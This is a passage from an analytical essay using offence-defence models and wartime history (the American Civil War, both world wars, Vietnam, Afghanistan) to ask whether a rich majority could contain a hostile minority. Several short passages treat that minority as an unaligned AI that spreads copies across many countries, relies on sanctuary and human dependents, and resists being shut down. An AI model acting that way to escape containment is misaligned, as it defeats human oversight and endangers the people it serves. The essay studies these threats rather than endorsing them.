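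The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate the early part of this pattern. The Allies ran a long disinformation campaign that made the Germans guard many possible landing places, so the landing forces met only part of the German army. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both sides had had much larger forces, the Germans could have defended all the plausible beaches more easily.

In their second model, an attacker wants a "zero day", a software flaw that the software's makers and users don't know about. Both sides search a program with *N* flaws, and each finds a random selection whose size is proportional to its effort. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If the attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*, the expected number of zero days is *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* until one side has found everything.

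If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker expects 0.9 zero days, since the two have probably found different flaws. If each finds five, the attacker expects 2.5, and if each finds all ten, the attacker has none.

If one secret flaw in a program is enough for a catastrophe, a majority with 99 times the minority's resources is safe only once it has found practically all of the flaws. Suppose there are 10,000, and the majority finds 99 for every one that the minority finds. When the minority has found 10, the majority has missed about nine of them. When the minority has found 50, the majority has found 4,950 and missed about 25 of the minority's. Even when the majority has found 9,900, the minority has found 100 and can still expect to have one that the majority has missed.

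The model leaves out the possibility, noted by Garfinkel and Dafoe, that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour the defender. It also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding, which defenders must find faster than they appear. Finally, it treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it, but in practice someone has to write a patch and install it everywhere.

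Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce the pattern:

- Full protection at any one point stops an attack there.
- With enough spending, the defender can give every point full protection at the same time.
- At some lower level of spending, the attacker is likely to find a point where it is much stronger than the defender.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something worthwhile if it succeeds at one.

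They doubt that missile defence meets the condition about protecting every point at the same time. In their example, a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, so 4% of the missiles get through. If an enemy fires 100 missiles, the ship should expect to be hit by four, and if both sides use ten times as many, by 40. Growth would start to help the ship only if its interceptors formed something like a solid wall, so that a missile on any path would collide with one. But interceptors that close together would interfere with each other and might destroy each other, and a ship can carry only a limited number.

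This result concerns growth at a constant ratio, so a richer defender could still protect itself by buying more interceptors per missile. By the same calculation, practically no missiles would get through if there were 99 interceptors for each one. The calculation assumes that interceptors fail independently, but a broken radar could make many fail at once.

Garfinkel and Dafoe are far from certain, but they think swarms of defensive drones could come closer to complete coverage, because drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. They leave pathogen attacks and various forms of terrorism for future work, so their result doesn't yet cover the attacks that writers on catastrophic risk worry about most.

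### When the defence gives the attacker something to work on

In these models the defender's spending keeps its value whatever the attacker does. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) drops this assumption for AI in cybersecurity. In its model, the attacker's AI makes attacks stronger and the defender's AI less effective, for example by learning to avoid detection or by flooding it with false alarms. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount.

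His formula is a version of the ratio form. Suppose an attacker without AI gets into a system 10% of the time, and the defender then installs AI that makes its defences count for ten times as much. The attacker's chance falls to 1.1%. If the attacker then builds AI that halves the effectiveness of the defender's AI, its chance rises to 2%. This part of the attacker's investment would have been wasted against a defender without AI. So the attacker gains more from another unit of AI when the defender has AI too.

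The defender's spending may still be worthwhile, since the attacker in the example does far worse than the 10% it started with. In Bono's worked cases, the attacker's best response to rising defence spending can be to spend more at first, but eventually the defence becomes so strong that the attacker does better by spending less.

Bono also considers a version of the problem with many targets. A company has to watch many "attack surfaces", the places where an intruder might get in, such as its email, laptops and cloud servers. If it divides a fixed capacity for examining warning signs equally among 100 surfaces, each gets 1%. But what the company learns on one surface may help on another, as when a strange login on a laptop helps to explain a strange email. If information from each surface is fully useful on all the others, every surface benefits from the whole capacity. If the information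 is only a tenth as useful elsewhere, each surface still benefits from about 11% of the capacity.

This is a partial answer to the calculation in which the majority divides 99 units over 100 targets, because defenders can use the same knowledge in many places without using it up. Full sharing stops extra surfaces from making each unit of defence less effective relative to attack, but the chance that the attacker gets in somewhere still rises with the number of surfaces. If the chance is 1.1% at each of 100 surfaces, the attacker gets in through at least one 67% of the time. Bono also leaves out the cost of achieving full sharing and doesn't test the model against data on real attacks.

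He also argues, outside his formal model, that companies will probably spend too much on protecting themselves and too little on sharing information. A company that protects itself well may divert the attacker to another company. In that case, some of the majority's spending only changes which of its members gets attacked.

### Whether there is one balance between attack and defence

An essay on the blog The Course Correct argues that there is no single balance between offence and defence, contrary to the common claims that a technology favours one or the other and that investment could make the world "defence-dominant". In its imaginary example, seizing half of mountainous Nationplace costs Countryland three times as much as it costs Nationplace to prevent it. Seizing all of Nationplace might cost only as much as defending it, because Nationplace has too few people to guard the whole country.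 Invading Stateground, which has a long exposed coast, might cost Countryland half as much as it costs to defend.

Better protection against one kind of attack can make another more likely. Suppose Countryland builds walls that keep out Nationplace's army. A third state, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled a highly transmissible pathogen but has never used it, for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls would also keep infected people inside Countryland, so Stateground could attack Countryland with the pathogen without that fear.

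This is a good objection to slogans about defence-dominance, but it doesn't undermine the formulas, because Garfinkel and Dafoe define each balance for a particular aim, kind of conflict and set of actors. A majority does have to work out its odds separately for each kind of attack rather than rely on an average, because the minority will choose the kind that suits it best. A majority that is safe from missiles and computer intrusions but poorly protected against disease should judge its safety by its protection against disease.

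The essay also notes that a country can be good at defending itself and bad at disarming its enemies. Paul Christiano suggests that the majority could stop unaligned AI outright, but to shut down the AI's machines, the majority would have to attack and break through the minority's defences. A majority that can protect its own cities might still be unable to do that.

### What it takes to hold every target

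A general condition comes out of the cases in which one successful attack is enough. Suppose the minority can send its whole force, *A*, against any one of *N* targets, and the majority can't tell which it will choose. Let *c*(*A*) be the cost of protecting one target against that whole force. To hold all of them, the majority must commit more than

*N* × *c*(*A*)

If some targets cost more to protect than others, the majority has to add up the separate costs.

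The cost of protecting one target depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is the amount the defender must spend to cancel one unit of the attacker's spending. If the ratio is 1, a majority that spends 99 times as much as the minority can protect up to 98 targets with something to spare. If defenders need to spend only a third as much as attackers, which is an old rule of thumb for armies, the majority can protect 296. If they need to spend ten times as much, it can protect nine.

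When luck affects the outcome, the majority also has to decide how much risk it will accept. In the ratio form with *m* at 1, limiting the attacker's chance of success at a single target to 1% takes 99 times the attacker's investment, so the majority can protect exactly one target to that standard. With *m* at 2, it takes about ten times the attacker's investment, and the majority can protect nine targets. But 1% is a high risk when a successful attack would be catastrophic. Cutting the chance to 1 in 10,000, with *m* still at 2, takes slightly over 99.99 times the attacker's investment for each target, and the majority can't quite protect even one.

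The majority can spend less when one purchase protects many targets. Once programmers have written a patch, they can copy it to a million computers for almost nothing, though people still have to install it. Air filters don't offer this saving, because somebody has to buy one for each building. The majority can also save a great deal if it learns which target the minority will attack, since it then needs to protect only that target against the minority's whole force.

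## Wars of attrition that the richer side won

A majority that can't stop every attack may still wear its attacker down. Attrition means destroying an opponent's people and equipment faster than the opponent can replace them. The richer side has often won wars of this kind, including the American Civil War and both world wars. In each case it spent years losing battles or territory and suffered enormous losses before it won.

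### Losses against replacements

Suppose two armies of 100,000 soldiers face each other. One loses 10,000 soldiers a month and receives 8,000 recruits, so it will be gone in 50 months. The other loses 15,000 a month and receives 15,000, so as long as the recruits keep coming, it stays the same size and wins the war despite its heavier losses.

In 1914 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester asked how the sizes of the armies affect their loss rates. His best-known model, which MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets out with several variations, describes a battle in which every unit can see the enemy and aim at it. If *R* red units are fighting *G* green ones, then

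d*R*/d*t* = −*gG* and d*G*/d*t* = −*rR*

Here *r* and *g* measure effectiveness, the number of enemy units that each red or green unit destroys in a given time. The quantities *rR*² and *gG*² both fall at the rate 2*rgRG*, so the difference between them stays constant. Whichever side starts with the larger quantity still has units left when the other has none. This is Lanchester's square law, under which a side's strength is its effectiveness times the square of its numbers. If there are twice as many reds as greens but each green is three times as effective, the reds are stronger by 4 to 3. Numbers are squared because a larger force both fires more shots and has more units for the enemy to destroy.

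Lanchester thought hand-to-hand fighting was different, because only so many people can reach the enemy at once. Guns fired blindly into an area are different too, because they hit less often as the targets thin out. Both cases follow the linear law, in which a side's strength is its effectiveness times its numbers, rather than times the square of its numbers.

A force outnumbered 99 to 1 must be 99 times as effective as its opponent to fight to a draw under the linear law, and 9,801 (99²) times as effective under the square law.

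The larger figure applies only if all 99 of the majority's units fight at the same time. If the small force can catch them one after another, the majority's strength falls by a factor of 99, so the small force again needs to be only 99 times as effective. Spreading out also helps the small force against blind fire. If it occupies ten times the area, it is hit a tenth as often and needs to be only 9.9 times as effective.

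MacKay also considers a small force that finds targets everywhere while most of its enemies can't engage it. Suppose one unit faces 99 and is 300 times as effective as each of them. In his model, by the time the small force has lost half its strength, the large one is down to about 22 units. If the square law applies from then on, the large force still wins, with about 20 of its 99 units left.

Neither Lanchester's square law nor his linear law fits recorded battles well. Historians have unusually good daily figures for Kursk, the 1943 tank battle between Germany and the Soviet Union, and for the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944–45. Lucas and Turkes (*Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*) found that none of the basic laws fits particularly well and that many variants fit about equally well. Fricker had already rejected both laws for the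 Ardennes in *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998). Pincombe and Pincombe (*Mass action models of Falklands War battles*, 2016) found that models of this type explained at most 10% of the variation in six battles of the Falklands War.

MacKay is not surprised by the poor fit, because accurate figures are hard to collect during the constant slaughter that the model assumes, and good figures usually describe a series of small engagements. Researchers have also tried a looser formula that raises each side's numbers to whatever power best fits the data. One analysis of a range of battles, reported by MacKay, implies a power of 0.7. At that power, a force facing 99 times its numbers would need to be only about 25 times as effective. But the best-fitting power varies so much from battle to battle that the formula is little use for predicting the next one.

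The basic equations also leave out reinforcements, which can matter more in a long war than the result of any one battle.

### The American Civil War

In 1861 eleven Southern states fought to leave the United States as the Confederacy. In the 1860 census, those states had about 9 million people, 3.5 million of them enslaved, and the rest of the country, the Union, had about 22 million. The Union had nearly four times the Confederacy's free population. Its lead in industry was much larger, as its factories made more than 90% of the country's manufactured goods.

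The Union still needed four years to win. It lost the first large battle, at Bull Run in July 1861, and failed to take the Confederate capital in 1862. It lost badly at Fredericksburg that December and again at Chancellorsville the following May. The war turned only in July 1863, when Union armies won at Gettysburg and captured Vicksburg, which gave them control of the Mississippi.

William Stoddard, one of Abraham Lincoln's secretaries, recalled the president saying after Fredericksburg that if the armies fought the same battle every day for a week, the Confederate army would disappear and the Union army would still be mighty. The Union had about 120,000 men at Fredericksburg and lost about 12,600, while the Confederates had about 75,000 and lost about 5,300. At those rates the Union army would have run out first, in ten days, and the Confederate army in fourteen. Lincoln's conclusion makes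 sense only if both sides keep replacing their losses, because the Union lost 2.4 men for every Confederate lost but had nearly four times as many free people to draw on.

Ulysses S. Grant fought on roughly these terms in Virginia in 1864. Between early May and mid-June he lost about 55,000 men, nearly half his starting force. Robert E. Lee lost about 33,000, which was around half of his. Grant could replace most of his losses, but Lee could not. The Union also drew recruits from the Confederacy's population, including around half of the roughly 180,000 Black men who served in the Union army.

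Even so, the Union nearly gave up. In August 1864 Lincoln expected to lose the coming election to a party whose platform called for an end to the fighting, and the capture of Atlanta in September probably won it for him. By the traditional count, about 360,000 Union soldiers died in the war, compared with about 260,000 Confederates.

### The First World War

At the start of the First World War, the Allies, led by Britain, France and Russia, had 5.2 times the population of the Central Powers, led by Germany and Austria-Hungary. They also had 2.9 times the gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year (Broadberry and Harrison, 2005, *The Economics of World War I*). The GDP ratio rose to 3.2 by November 1916 and 4.6 by November 1918, after the United States had joined the Allies and Russia had dropped out.

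These ratios include colonies, which were often too poor and too far away to contribute much. For the great powers alone, the ratio was 1.8 in 1914 and 1916 and 2.5 in 1918.

These figures all use each country's output in 1913. During the war, output rose by about 15% in Britain and 13% in the United States, while it fell by 18% in Germany, 27% in Austria and 36% in France. Adjusting for these changes raises the great-power ratio for 1918 from 2.5 to roughly 3.4.

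Germany planned to defeat France within six weeks, before the Allies' wealth could affect the outcome. The French and British stopped the German army at the Marne in September 1914, but by then the Allies had lost most of Belgium and important coal and iron districts in north-eastern France. They later lost Serbia and much of Romania, and Russia collapsed in 1917. The Allies took more than four years to win.

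*Why the Rich Won* (Harrison 2004) finds that in the First World War the Allies mobilised 1.6 times as many soldiers as the Central Powers and made 2.1 times as many machine guns and 2.6 times as many aircraft, but less artillery. About 5.4 million Allied servicemen died, against 4.0 million on the other side. These deaths were 0.7% of the Allies' population, including the colonies, and 2.6% of the Central Powers'.

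The decisive losses for the Central Powers were economic. Britain's naval blockade at first stopped only arms and munitions, but the Allies extended it to food and raw materials in early 1915, according to 1914-1918-online's *Organization of War Economies*. Germany's mobilisation made the shortages worse. The army took young men and horses from the farms, and making explosives used up nitrates farmers needed for fertiliser. The government held food prices down, which gave farmers less reason to sell, and townspeople went hungry.

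Broadberry and Harrison conclude that in the First World War, Germany's economy failed before its army did. When the German army broke through the Allied lines in March 1918, many of its underfed soldiers stopped to eat and drink what they found in the trenches. The war ended that November with the German army still on foreign soil.

### The Second World War

Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, estimates the output of the great powers on each side for every year. His corrected figures give these ratios:

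| Year | Allied output for each unit of Axis output | Soviet output for each unit of German output |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 1939 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 1940 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 1941 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 1942 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1943 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| 1944 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| 1945 | 5.0 | 1.1 |

The Allied total includes the United States and the Soviet Union from the beginning, although neither entered the war against Germany until 1941. After France fell in June 1940, Britain and its empire fought on almost alone. Britain's own output that year was 56% of the combined output of Germany, Austria and Italy.

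By 1942, before the Allies began to win, Britain, France and their original partners had lost territory where about 260 million people had lived before the war. If every territory had kept its prewar income, the Allies' lead in output would have shrunk to 1.3 to 1, or 1.1 to 1 without China. But the Axis gained less from conquest than it had hoped. Germany extracted 30% to 40% of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, but much less from the poorer farming regions of eastern Europe.

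The ratio of Allied to Axis output barely moved between 1940 and 1943, but the ratio of military spending more than doubled. Multiplying each great power's output by the share it spent on the military gives a rough spending ratio of 1.1 in 1940, 1.3 in 1941, 2.1 in 1942 and 2.4 in 1943. Most of the change came from the United States, whose military spending rose from 2% of national income to 43%. The US economy also grew by 56% between 1940 and 1945 on Harrison's figures, or by 72% according to CEPR's *The Economics of the Second World War*.

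The Allies' greater wealth allowed them to produce more weapons. Between 1942 and 1944 they made 2.6 times as many combat aircraft as the Axis, 3.1 times as many guns and 4.7 times as many tanks. *Resource mobilization for World War II* quotes Raymond Goldsmith, an economist who had worked for the US War Production Board, who dated the Allies' decisive superiority over Germany to 1944, more than four years after the war began.

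The Soviet Union was an exception to the general pattern. In 1942 its economy was only about 70% as large as Germany's, but it built about 24,400 tanks and self-propelled guns while Germany built 6,200. It did this by devoting 61% of its output to the war and concentrating on a few standard weapons. A hostile minority could build more weapons than a richer opponent in the same way.

### The Battle of the Atlantic

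Britain imported much of its food and nearly all of its oil by sea. Germany tried to cut off these supplies by sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could build them. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, or U-boats, thought that this would take about 700,000 tons a month. US Navy figures from the end of the war compare the ships that the Allies and neutral countries lost from all causes with the new ships that American and British yards built, in millions of gross tons:

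| Year | Lost | Built |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| 1941 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| 1942 | 8.2 | 7.2 |
| 1943 | 3.6 | 14.6 |
| 1944 | 1.4 | 13.3 |

From 1940 to 1942, Allied shipping losses exceeded construction by nearly 7 million tons. In 1943 the Allies more than made up the deficit, mostly because American yards mass-produced a plain freighter called the Liberty ship. The yards cut the average time to build one from about eight months to about six weeks.

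New ships replaced lost tonnage but not lost crews and cargoes, so the Allies also paid for warships to escort merchant ships in convoys. The physicist Patrick Blackett, who led a research group at the British Admiralty, estimated that each additional escort saved two or three merchant ships a year. His group also found that large convoys lost about as many ships as small ones, and therefore a smaller share. The perimeter of an 80-ship convoy is only about a seventh longer than that of a 40-ship convoy, so it needs few extra escorts. Running larger convoys gave the Allies more protection from the escorts they already had.

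The escorts still had to find the U-boats. New short-wave radar could detect a surfaced U-boat at night, and radio direction-finders could locate one when it reported to headquarters. Long-range aircraft forced U-boats to dive, and submerged U-boats were too slow to keep up with most convoys.

From mid-1941 British codebreakers read much of the German navy's radio traffic, so the Admiralty could steer convoys around waiting U-boats. In February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to a more complex version of the Enigma cipher machine, which the British could not break until December. Meanwhile, German codebreakers were reading a cipher that the Allies used for their convoys. Money helped here too, since the US Navy could afford to build more than a hundred fast machines to attack the new Enigma.

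In May 1943 Germany lost about 41 U-boats, and Dönitz withdrew most of the others from the North Atlantic. Harrison records 244 new German submarines in 1942, 270 in 1943 and 189 in 1944. Annual losses over those years rose from about 86 to about 240 and then about 250, so by 1944 Germany was losing submarines faster than it built them.

The Allies won partly because they far outspent Germany. Between 1942 and 1944 the United States and Britain built about 7,400 major naval vessels for all theatres, while Germany built about 700 submarines. But the Allies were slow to put some of their resources where they were needed. In early 1943 they had only a few dozen very-long-range aircraft to cover the middle of the North Atlantic, although American factories were building thousands of four-engined bombers.

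Their defence also let attacks through throughout the war, and more than 30,000 merchant seamen from British ships died. Britain could survive the loss of thousands of ships because no single ship was essential.

### Whether wealth decided these wars

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy argued that the side with greater productive resources has usually won long wars between coalitions. Harrison agrees about the Second World War, but argues that economic weight decided the outcome only after about 1942. Until then, strategy and fighting skill gave the Axis victories over richer opponents.

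Richard Overy, who wrote *Why the Allies Won* (1995), objected that Harrison's account leaves out moral, political, technical and organisational factors. Broadberry and Harrison reply that these factors changed in response to the war. An army that lost a battle would reform its organisation, improve its tactics and work on morale. This usually succeeded as far as its resources allowed, but no reform could make up for a lack of them. Harrison contrasts the failed landing at Gallipoli in 1915, which the Allies could absorb, with Stalingrad, where Germany lost an entire army in the winter of 1942–43 and the Axis could not absorb the loss.

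Broadberry and Harrison find that income per head, distance from the fighting and time spent at war account for 91% of the variation in how many men 19 countries and colonies mobilised in the First World War. This is strong evidence about who could raise armies, but it doesn't test whether larger armies won.

Their reply to Overy explains well why a richer side recovers from defeats, but not why it survives long enough to recover. Harrison accepts that economic factors took effect only after the Battle of the Marne in 1914 and the Battle of Moscow in 1941 had ended Germany's hopes of a quick victory. Economic weight can't easily explain Moscow, because Soviet output that year was slightly below Germany's. Harrison treats the Soviet Union as an exception, a poor country that mobilised like a rich one. But Germany had sent most of its army there. If the Soviet Union had collapsed as Russia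 did in 1917, the Allies might have had to settle for much less than victory, despite their overall advantage of two to one.

Phillips O'Brien argues in *How the War Was Won* (2015) that the largest land battles destroyed surprisingly little equipment. The tanks Germany lost in the main fighting at Kursk, for example, amounted to a small fraction of a year's production. He thinks Allied aircraft and ships did more, by stopping factories from making weapons and destroying weapons on their way to the front. This is compatible with the economic explanation, since only rich countries could build such air forces and navies, but it implies that the result depended heavily on what they bought.

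Fighting skill mattered too, though probably not enough to change the result. T. N. Dupuy, the military analyst whose work Hirshleifer used, estimated that German soldiers inflicted about 50% more casualties, man for man, than the British and American troops they fought. Other historians dispute his figure. Even if it is right, a 50% advantage would offset an enemy 1.5 times as numerous under Lanchester's linear law and only 1.22 times as numerous under the square law. In 1943 and 1944 the Allies had about 1.9 times as many servicemen as the Axis in the west and the Pacific, and an even larger lead in most weapons.

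Kennedy later gave more credit to problem-solving. His *Engineers of Victory* (2013) is about the people who solved problems such as how to get convoys safely across the Atlantic. The U-boat campaign supports both his books. The Allies could not have survived the losses of 1942 without their shipyards, but they also needed radar, codebreakers and better convoy tactics to reduce those losses.

### Four conditions for winning by attrition

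Four conditions helped the richer side in all three wars, and a large economy does not guarantee any of them.

The richer side had time to mobilise. The United States needed about three years to raise its military spending from 2% of national income to 43%, and in both world wars its eventual allies did most of the fighting while it prepared. If a pathogen spread around the world in weeks, the majority would not have that time, so it would have to build most of its defences before the attack.

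Much of the richer side's industry was also out of the enemy's reach. Confederate armies hardly touched Northern industry, and the Axis could not bomb Detroit. In 1941 the Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 factories east, away from the German advance. Most of China's industry, by contrast, was within Japan's reach. China had 3.1 times the population of Japan's empire and 1.4 times the output, but its economy disintegrated after Japan attacked in 1937. Distance would give a majority much less protection against an enemy that attacks through computer networks.

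The enemy was also easy to find, which helped the richer side. Armies held front lines, and everyone knew where the main ports and industrial cities were. U-boats were harder to find, and the Allies suffered heavily until they learned to detect them. An AI that had copied itself onto computers in many countries might be even harder to find. The majority would then be like Lanchester's blind gunners, whose fire becomes less effective as their targets spread out.

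Finally, the richer side could keep fighting despite losses that were sometimes catastrophic. Harrison puts Soviet war deaths at 18% to 19% of the working population. The Allies won both world wars, but a Soviet statistician's estimates, reproduced by Broadberry and Harrison, put total deaths at 20 million in the First and 55 million in the Second.

Broadberry and Harrison think that resources mattered more in the world wars than in any period before or since. The main combatants had to devote more than half their national income to the fighting, so the size of that income was crucial. After 1945, nuclear weapons let any rich or large country acquire devastating force for a few billion dollars. A minority with 1% of the world's output today could afford that hundreds of times over every year.

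## Wars in which economic superiority did not bring victory or safety

In more than a quarter of the wars since 1800 between much stronger states and much weaker opponents, the stronger side failed to win. But most of these failures happened on the weaker side's land, so the figure is more limited evidence than it first appears about whether a rich majority can protect itself.

### The record since 1800

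The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft collected the standard data on these wars in *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001). He measured each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces, then halved the stronger side's total because big powers have commitments elsewhere. He kept the wars in which the halved total was still at least five times the weaker side's. In 1965, for example, the United States had 194 million people and 2.5 million in uniform, while North Vietnam had 19 million and 256,000. After the halving, and with allies included, he puts the ratio at 53 to 1.

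His 2005 book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, divides the record into fifty-year periods:

| Period | Wars | Won by the weaker side |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–49 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–99 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–49 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–99 | 43 | 51.2% |

From 1800 to 2003, the weaker side won 28.5% of 200 wars. That share includes stalemates and unfinished wars if the book follows the 2001 article, which counts them as defeats for the stronger side.

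Multiplying people by soldiers also makes gaps look bigger than they are. A country with 3.2 times its neighbour's population and 3.2 times its soldiers counts as ten times as strong, just enough to be included in the data. A majority with 99 times as many of both would count as 9,801 times as strong, or about 4,900 times after the halving. Even the ratio for Vietnam is far lower. The measure also leaves out money, because national income figures don't go back far enough. China counts as the strong side in its war with Japan in 1894–95, although Japan had gone much further in modernizing its industry and army.

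Arreguín-Toft explains the upsets by strategy. A side fights directly if it tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces, and indirectly if it tries to break the enemy's will. Guerrillas who avoid battle and wear down an occupier fight indirectly, and so does a great power that bombs cities. When both sides took the same approach, the stronger one won 76% of the time. When they took opposite approaches, the weaker one won 63% of the time. Wars of opposite approaches also lasted longer, 4.9 years on average compared with 2.7. He thinks the delay defeats the stronger side because leaders who promised a quick victory have to escalate or look incompetent, and support at home falls.

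Arreguín-Toft's explanation fits individual wars better than it fits the rise in victories by the weaker side. Cases in which the two sides took opposite approaches made up 5.9% of the total in the first half of the nineteenth century and 22.2% in the second half of the twentieth. At the success rates he reports, that shift would have raised the weaker side's share of victories from about 26% to about 33%, but it actually rose from 12% to 51%, so something else must have changed too. He discusses the spread of modern small arms, the rise of nationalism in the colonies and the Cold War, in which one superpower often armed the other's opponents. If superpower support mattered much, some of the "weak" winners were much stronger than their population and army suggest.

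### Counting the wrong things

Perhaps people and soldiers are poor measures of strength. Biddle (2006) claims in *Military Power* that the usual measures are "no better than coin flips at predicting real military outcomes". The measure most common in academic work, the Composite Indicator of National Capability, combines military spending, military personnel, energy use, iron and steel production, urban population and total population.

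Biddle thinks that how an army fights matters more than economic superiority. By 1914 firepower had become so deadly that troops who massed in the open were likely to be killed. Since 1918 successful armies have spread out, used cover, moved in small independent units and combined infantry, tanks and artillery so that each protects the others. Biddle calls this the modern system. Many armies can't fight this way, and they lose their soldiers before superior numbers have any effect.

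Biddle's best illustration is the 1991 Gulf War. The closest forecast of American casualties was more than twice the real number, and some official projections were over 200 times too high. The forecasters had given too much weight to Iraq's equipment and too little to how badly its army would use it. Biddle's theory covers land wars for territory, but not guerrilla wars or nuclear, chemical and biological war, so a majority can't use it to work out how to stop a pathogen. But if counting tanks and factories is a poor way to predict even tank battles, there is little reason to trust it for less conventional kinds of conflict.

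In a direct reply, *Economic Development and Military Effectiveness*, Beckley (2010) argued that wealth does predict fighting power if one considers an economy's level of development as well as its size. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Measuring Military Might* (2010), his sample was 381 battles. In fighting between 1898 and 1987, the more developed side consistently did better soldier for soldier. Once Beckley allowed for development, culture and education no longer made a significant difference, and democracy seemed to make armies slightly worse.

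In *The Power of Nations* (2018), Michael Beckley argued that a country must feed, police and protect its own people before it can use what is left against anybody else. GDP includes the resources used for this upkeep, so it overstates the power of poor countries with large populations. As a rough correction, Beckley multiplied GDP by GDP per head. On Angus Maddison's historical estimates, China's economy in 1850 was about four times the size of Britain's, but its income per head was about a quarter of Britain's, so the two were roughly equal by Beckley's measure. That makes Britain's victory over China in the First Opium War a few years earlier less surprising. Beckley found that net measures of this kind predicted the outcomes of great-power wars and disputes over the past 200 years more accurately than gross measures such as GDP.

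So Biddle and Beckley disagree less than it seems. Both think raw totals mislead, but Beckley adds that a better measure of resources corrects much of the inaccuracy. Fighting well, soldier for soldier, is still not enough to win a war. American troops fought very effectively in Vietnam, and the United States lost.

Beckley's correction, which multiplies each side's GDP by its GDP per head, gives an odd result in the 99-to-1 case. Suppose the majority has $99 trillion a year and eight billion people, and the minority has $1 trillion and a million people, with AI doing most of its work. Income per head is then about $12,000 for the majority and $1 million for the minority, which makes the minority more than four fifths as strong as the majority. Beckley designed his measure for countries, so this is not a real estimate of military strength. But the underlying point still holds, because most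 of what the majority produces already goes on keeping eight billion people alive, an expense that a minority made up largely of machines doesn't have.

### Failed conquests: Vietnam and Afghanistan

A rich power at war can fail to subdue a poorer one abroad (a failed conquest) or fail to protect its own people and territory (a failed defence). Most of the wars that made strong powers look weak after 1945 were failed conquests.

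The United States sent combat troops to Vietnam in 1965 to keep South Vietnam independent and non-communist. It left in 1973, and North Vietnam took the South two years later. The Congressional Research Service has estimated the direct cost to the United States at $111 billion in the prices of the time, or $738 billion in 2011 dollars. About 58,000 Americans died. In 1995 the Vietnamese government put the deaths of North Vietnamese and Vietcong fighters at 1.1 million, or about 19 for every American death.

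The United States failed to win in Vietnam partly because its spending did so little damage for the money. Between 1965 and 1968 it bombed North Vietnam to make it stop supporting the guerrillas in the South. According to a CIA analysis in the Pentagon Papers, the United States spent $6.60 for each dollar of damage it did in 1965, and $9.60 in 1966. The raids also made the North Vietnamese angrier and more united. In big ground battles, American firepower usually destroyed the units it met, so the North moved more of its effort into guerrilla war. In that fighting, the same artillery and air strikes killed villagers and lost the Americans the support they needed. Even so, Arreguín-Toft judges that American forces had beaten the North militarily by 1969. The North's leaders waited until American opinion ended the war.

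Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) gives the classic explanation of why the richer side gave up first. A weak country fighting an invader is fighting for its survival, while the invader's survival is not at stake. The invader's public, or rival politicians if the country is a dictatorship, will therefore sooner or later ask why the war is worth continuing. Mack thought this follows from the imbalance itself, because the greater the gap in power, the less the strong side has to fear from losing and the more easily it can be persuaded to leave. The Vietnam War took only 2.3% of American GDP in 1968, its most expensive year.

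Arreguín-Toft objects that strong states often convince themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain fought two tiny Boer republics in 1899 because it believed that its route to India, and therefore its empire, depended on southern Africa. American leaders came to think that their credibility everywhere depended on Vietnam, and they limited the war mainly because they feared China would join in. Mack's theory also doesn't explain why some of these wars end in weeks and others drag on, or why the weak began to win more often. These are fair criticisms of the idea that power determines resolve, but they do less to weaken Mack's other point, that a country that can survive losing a war may eventually choose to lose it.

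The war in Afghanistan followed a similar course, though the economic gap was far larger. When the United States left in 2021, its economy was more than a thousand times the size of Afghanistan's. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that the United States had spent about $2.3 trillion on the war, including interest and veterans' care. That averages over $100 billion a year, several times Afghanistan's annual output. About 2,400 American service members died. At least 66,000 allied Afghan soldiers and police also died, more than the roughly 51,000 Taliban and other opposition fighters killed.

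The war in Afghanistan began in late 2001 as a conventional fight, with the Taliban trying to hold territory. Biddle describes how American bombing and allied Afghan infantry broke their lines near the village of Bai Beche in early November. A summary of Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book uses the campaign as an example of the United States winning in months where the Soviet Union had lost after a decade. But the Taliban regrouped, partly in Pakistan, fought on as guerrillas, and took Kabul in August 2021. Counting the war as an American defeat hardly changes Arreguín-Toft's totals, but it shows how much a judgment about who won can depend on when it is made.

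### Whether a failed conquest bears on containment

In the Vietnam War, the United States failed to get what it wanted in South-East Asia and withdrew. The weaker side did not bomb any American cities, and the United States was about as safe after the war as before. A country can repeatedly fail at conquest and still keep its own people safe, which is the goal of containment.

If Mack is right, the resemblance is weaker still, because his explanation depends on the strong side being able to withdraw. A majority whose enemy wants to kill it can't withdraw, so its stakes are as high as the minority's and its public has much less reason to tire of the effort. But a majority that regards the danger as remote or invented will behave much as Americans did about Vietnam, spending a small part of its income and doubting that it should spend even that much.

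Failed conquests are more directly relevant if the majority intends to disarm the minority, as Christiano's does. According to Arreguín-Toft, guerrilla war depends on a sanctuary, such as jungle or a friendly country across the border, and on a population willing to supply and hide the fighters. An AI might have both if its computers were in a state that refused to cooperate and enough people depended on its services. The majority would then be in roughly the American position, with overwhelming force but no good place to use it.

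The war in Afghanistan tested whether the United States could both conquer the country and protect itself from attack. It invaded because al-Qaeda had planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 there. It failed to build a lasting government, but no attack on that scale reached the United States from Afghanistan in the twenty years it stayed. It is very hard to say how much of this was due to the war and how much to police work and better airport security.

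### Failed defences: Song China and 11 September

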